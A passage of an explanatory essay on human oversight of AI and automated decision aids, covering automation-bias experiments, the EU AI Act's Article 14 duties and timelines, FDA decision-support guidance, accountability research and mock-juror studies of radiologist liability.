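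The percentages don't apply to a missile battery. Participants risked nothing by being wrong, whereas a Patriot crew that held fire might have died. Participants also answered before seeing the advice, while Patriot operators saw the software's classification from the start. And because participants decided alone, the survey can't detect failures like the one in the Tupolev's cockpit, where a copilot noticed the conflict but a superior had already settled it.

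The surveys also left out the problem of rare threats. Wrong advice was common in the experiment, whereas an operator may watch thousands of friendly flights for every missile. The surveys couldn't measure omission errors either, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Nobody had to follow a precedence rule, so the results can't show whether one would help.

A more realistic experiment would put trained crews in a simulator for long shifts with few real threats. Researchers could randomly assign some crews to follow the system unless they had contrary evidence, and others to hold fire until a second source confirmed the threat. They would need to count friendly aircraft shot down separately from missiles let through.

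Aviation can also learn from real flights. IATA, the airlines' trade association, and EUROCONTROL have produced a guide to using recorded flight data to assess whether pilots complied with advisories. Armed forces can learn from exercises. The Defense Science Board noted that the friend-or-foe signals had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

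## Do laws and liability make oversight effective?

Aviation law specifies which instruction pilots must follow when a controller and the collision avoidance system disagree. Laws on AI more often leave the decision to a person and require companies to make sure that person can oversee the system. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and credit scoring. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that provide such systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

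- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, says that authority is most often missing. A reviewer doesn't really have authority if their manager examines every override as an exception.

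Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system, but it doesn't set how many of the system's errors they must catch. It requires only that they be made aware of automation bias, which is a weak remedy. In a flight simulator study, students who had learned about both kinds of error followed fewer wrong prompts than other students but missed just as many events that the system didn't announce.

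The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the same resemblances mislead them both, the figure could be as high as 30%. Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches. If two people each recognise 90% of true matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 81%. That loss seems acceptable when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

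However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can deprive someone of their freedom. Article 14 does not require this check in medicine, so a single doctor may provide all the oversight.

### Which duties apply now

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

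| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | Since February 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Oversight of listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and biometric identification | From 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

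The July regulation also weakened the one relevant duty already in force. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Many systems will stay exempt for longer. If a company sells a system before the relevant date, Article 14 will apply to it only after its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. A private hospital could therefore buy an X-ray tool in 2030 that Article 14 doesn't cover, if the same version was on sale before August 2028. The Commission can also limit the oversight duty for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

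The requirements don't apply directly in civil aviation, but the EU must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military purposes.

### The American rule on reviewing a recommendation

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software that made it. Decision support software that meets four criteria doesn't count as a medical device. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text.

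Software that fails the test is a device, and its manufacturer has to meet the FDA's requirements for devices. The test doesn't create a general duty to make AI reviewable. Software that analyses X-rays or mammograms is a device however clearly it shows the basis for its suggestions, because another criterion rules out the exemption for anything that analyses medical images.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what information the software uses, how they built and tested it, and how well it performed. The FDA also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected data about the individual patient.

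Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar information may escape regulation, but one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours may not. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are "time critical".

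Excluding urgent decisions fits the evidence that time pressure makes people rely on AI more. For other decisions, the guidance mostly concerns what clinicians could review, not what they do review. In the experiments on explanations, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they could see the reasons for it. The guidance isn't binding. It mentions that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it sets no minimum for how many errors clinicians should catch.

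### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. He finds that people are unable to do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them.

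The second flaw follows from the first. An agency that wants to use an algorithm that is often wrong would normally have to defend its accuracy, but if a human reviews the output, the agency can reply that a person makes the final decision. If that person catches few of the errors, the public is hardly any safer but has less reason to object. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can also blame the reviewer.

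The evidence from safety-critical work supports a weaker version of the first claim. Reviewers do catch errors. The West Point cadets, for example, switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the easier rounds in which it was wrong. But Green's argument still holds as long as reviewers catch fewer errors than the people who approve the system assume, and nobody measures the difference.

Green criticizes oversight that nobody has tested, but agrees that a rule can require proof that oversight works. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned oversight would work. The public would then have to review and approve that case before the agency could go ahead.

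Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have reviewers monitor the system for a set time and count how many errors they detect and correctly override. The checklist takes few resources, but a reviewer who catches no errors may still pass. The experiment directly measures how well reviewers oversee the system, but it requires expertise and may need repeating whenever the software or the staff change.

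Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This might miss the worst cases, because a well-trained reviewer with a working stop button can clearly pass the checklist and still overlook most errors. It would be safer to choose systems for testing based on how much harm an overlooked error could do.

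A useful test also has to be fairly large. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20 errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. With 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74–85%. An AI that is wrong in 1% of cases would take about 20,000 cases to produce 200 errors, so testers would have to plant some errors. They would also need to count how often the reviewer overrides correct answers, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error.

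### Does any rule require such a test?

None of the rules described here, including Article 14, makes approval depend on reviewers catching a set share of the AI's errors. The European standards that could add such a requirement are still unfinished. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

The FDA's guidance on software that marks medical images comes closer to testing oversight, because it covers tests of whether a device helps clinicians. But a device can improve clinicians' average performance while they still miss most of its errors, as happened with the students who used the flight simulator's aid. A test of oversight would have to report results separately for the cases where the AI was wrong.

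Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a stricter system for clinical AI. They distinguish five levels of autonomy, from giving information to managing patients independently. An AI's authority to act would depend on evidence from the place where it is used, and the hospital would reduce or withdraw that authority if the conditions for granting it no longer held. The proposal includes controls for effective human review, but nobody has yet tested whether the scheme is practical or improves care.

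### Does being answerable make people check?

Rules can also hold reviewers responsible for their decisions in the hope of making them more careful. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that people in a simulated cockpit showed less automation bias if they felt accountable for their performance.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants using a fallible automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions than when they weren't. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to a failure to take other information into account and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement.

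*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that accountability also helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made experienced pilots accountable in a flight simulator and found no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots take responsibility for their flying whether or not an experimenter asks them to. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, but this doesn't show that the feeling made them careful, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

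Legal liability differs from the accountability in these experiments, where participants knew they would have to answer for their overall performance. A doctor has to defend a decision in court only if a patient was harmed, often years later, and before jurors who already know that the decision was wrong.

### What mock jurors thought of a missed bleed

In a 2026 experiment published in the journal *Nature Health*, researchers asked 282 people to imagine that they were jurors in a malpractice case (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The patient had suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed on a CT scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal.

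Participants in one study read one of two versions of a case about a radiologist who used AI. In the first, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist also read it beforehand, without the AI. The radiologist found no bleed in either version, and the patient suffered the same harm. Nearly 75% of participants who read the first version thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the second.

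If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The university's announcement says participants were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but its percentages work out to about 40%.

The experiment can't show whether the order of the readings or their number made the difference. A radiologist who looked twice after seeing the AI's flag might have seemed just as careful, since participants may just have thought that two looks showed more effort. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports the suggestion that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that doesn't fit well because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions.

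Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, which could make the difference larger or smaller. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, reports that nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

### Why liability may discourage disagreement

In the researchers' earlier experiment with the same hypothetical case, mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the bleed. According to AJMC, people also saw radiologists as more liable for missing something an AI had flagged than for a miss when no AI was used. A radiologist who makes a mistake is therefore legally safer if the AI made it too.

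Fear of lawsuits could change how radiologists treat patients. Suppose that missing a bleed does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. By the rule for raising an alarm, a radiologist should order the scan if the chance of a bleed is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. But if the AI has flagged the patient, and fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem 500 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the radiologist will order one whenever the chance is above about 0.2%. A patient with a 0.5% chance will get a scan that does more harm than good on average, even though the radiologist has examined the images carefully and correctly judged the risk to be low.

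If a radiologist nearly always goes along with the AI despite knowing that it is probably wrong, better explanations or more training wouldn't help, though an observer might take the behavior for automation bias. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes a similar argument in the Penn State announcement. If a radiologist disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong, the disagreement becomes evidence against them. The resulting deference causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests, and makes health care more expensive for everyone.

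Some extra caution after a flag is reasonable, since a flagged scan is more likely to show disease. But when a disease is rare, a good radiologist has to reject most of the flags. If each rejection carries a legal risk, the radiologist has a reason to accept false flags that the hospital wants a human reviewer to reject.

Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, report that mock jurors found the radiologist less liable when they saw data on how often the AI is wrong. A juror who learns that only one flag in forty is right can understand why a careful radiologist might dismiss one. Courts can only hear such figures if somebody has collected them, which is another reason for hospitals to record disagreements between radiologists and the AI and check how they turn out.

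The other possible protection is to read each scan before seeing the AI's result. This takes extra time, and in experiments, answering first didn't reliably make the final decision more accurate. A hospital might therefore adopt it mainly because it looks better in court, but more than half of the mock jurors still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

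### How the public blames hospitals

Patients may also blame the hospital. Choi, Kim and colleagues ran two studies of this for a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Public Health*, summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In the first study, they varied whether an AI, a doctor or both had been involved when medical care injured a patient. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to want to take legal action, when an AI had been involved than when only a doctor had.

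The second study compared three ways of working with an AI. In one, the AI did the main task and the doctor had a limited supervisory role. In another, the doctor reviewed a result the AI had produced. In the third, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's. People blamed the hospital significantly less in the third case and were less likely to say they would complain.

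This gives hospitals a reason to involve doctors more closely, which may be good for patients. But people were reacting to a description of the doctor's role, not to evidence that the doctor caught more errors. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaboration with doctors. A hospital could do that without checking whether its doctors ever correct the AI, and might still be blamed less when a patient is harmed. This is close to what Green fears, except that the reward for untested oversight would come from public opinion rather than a law.
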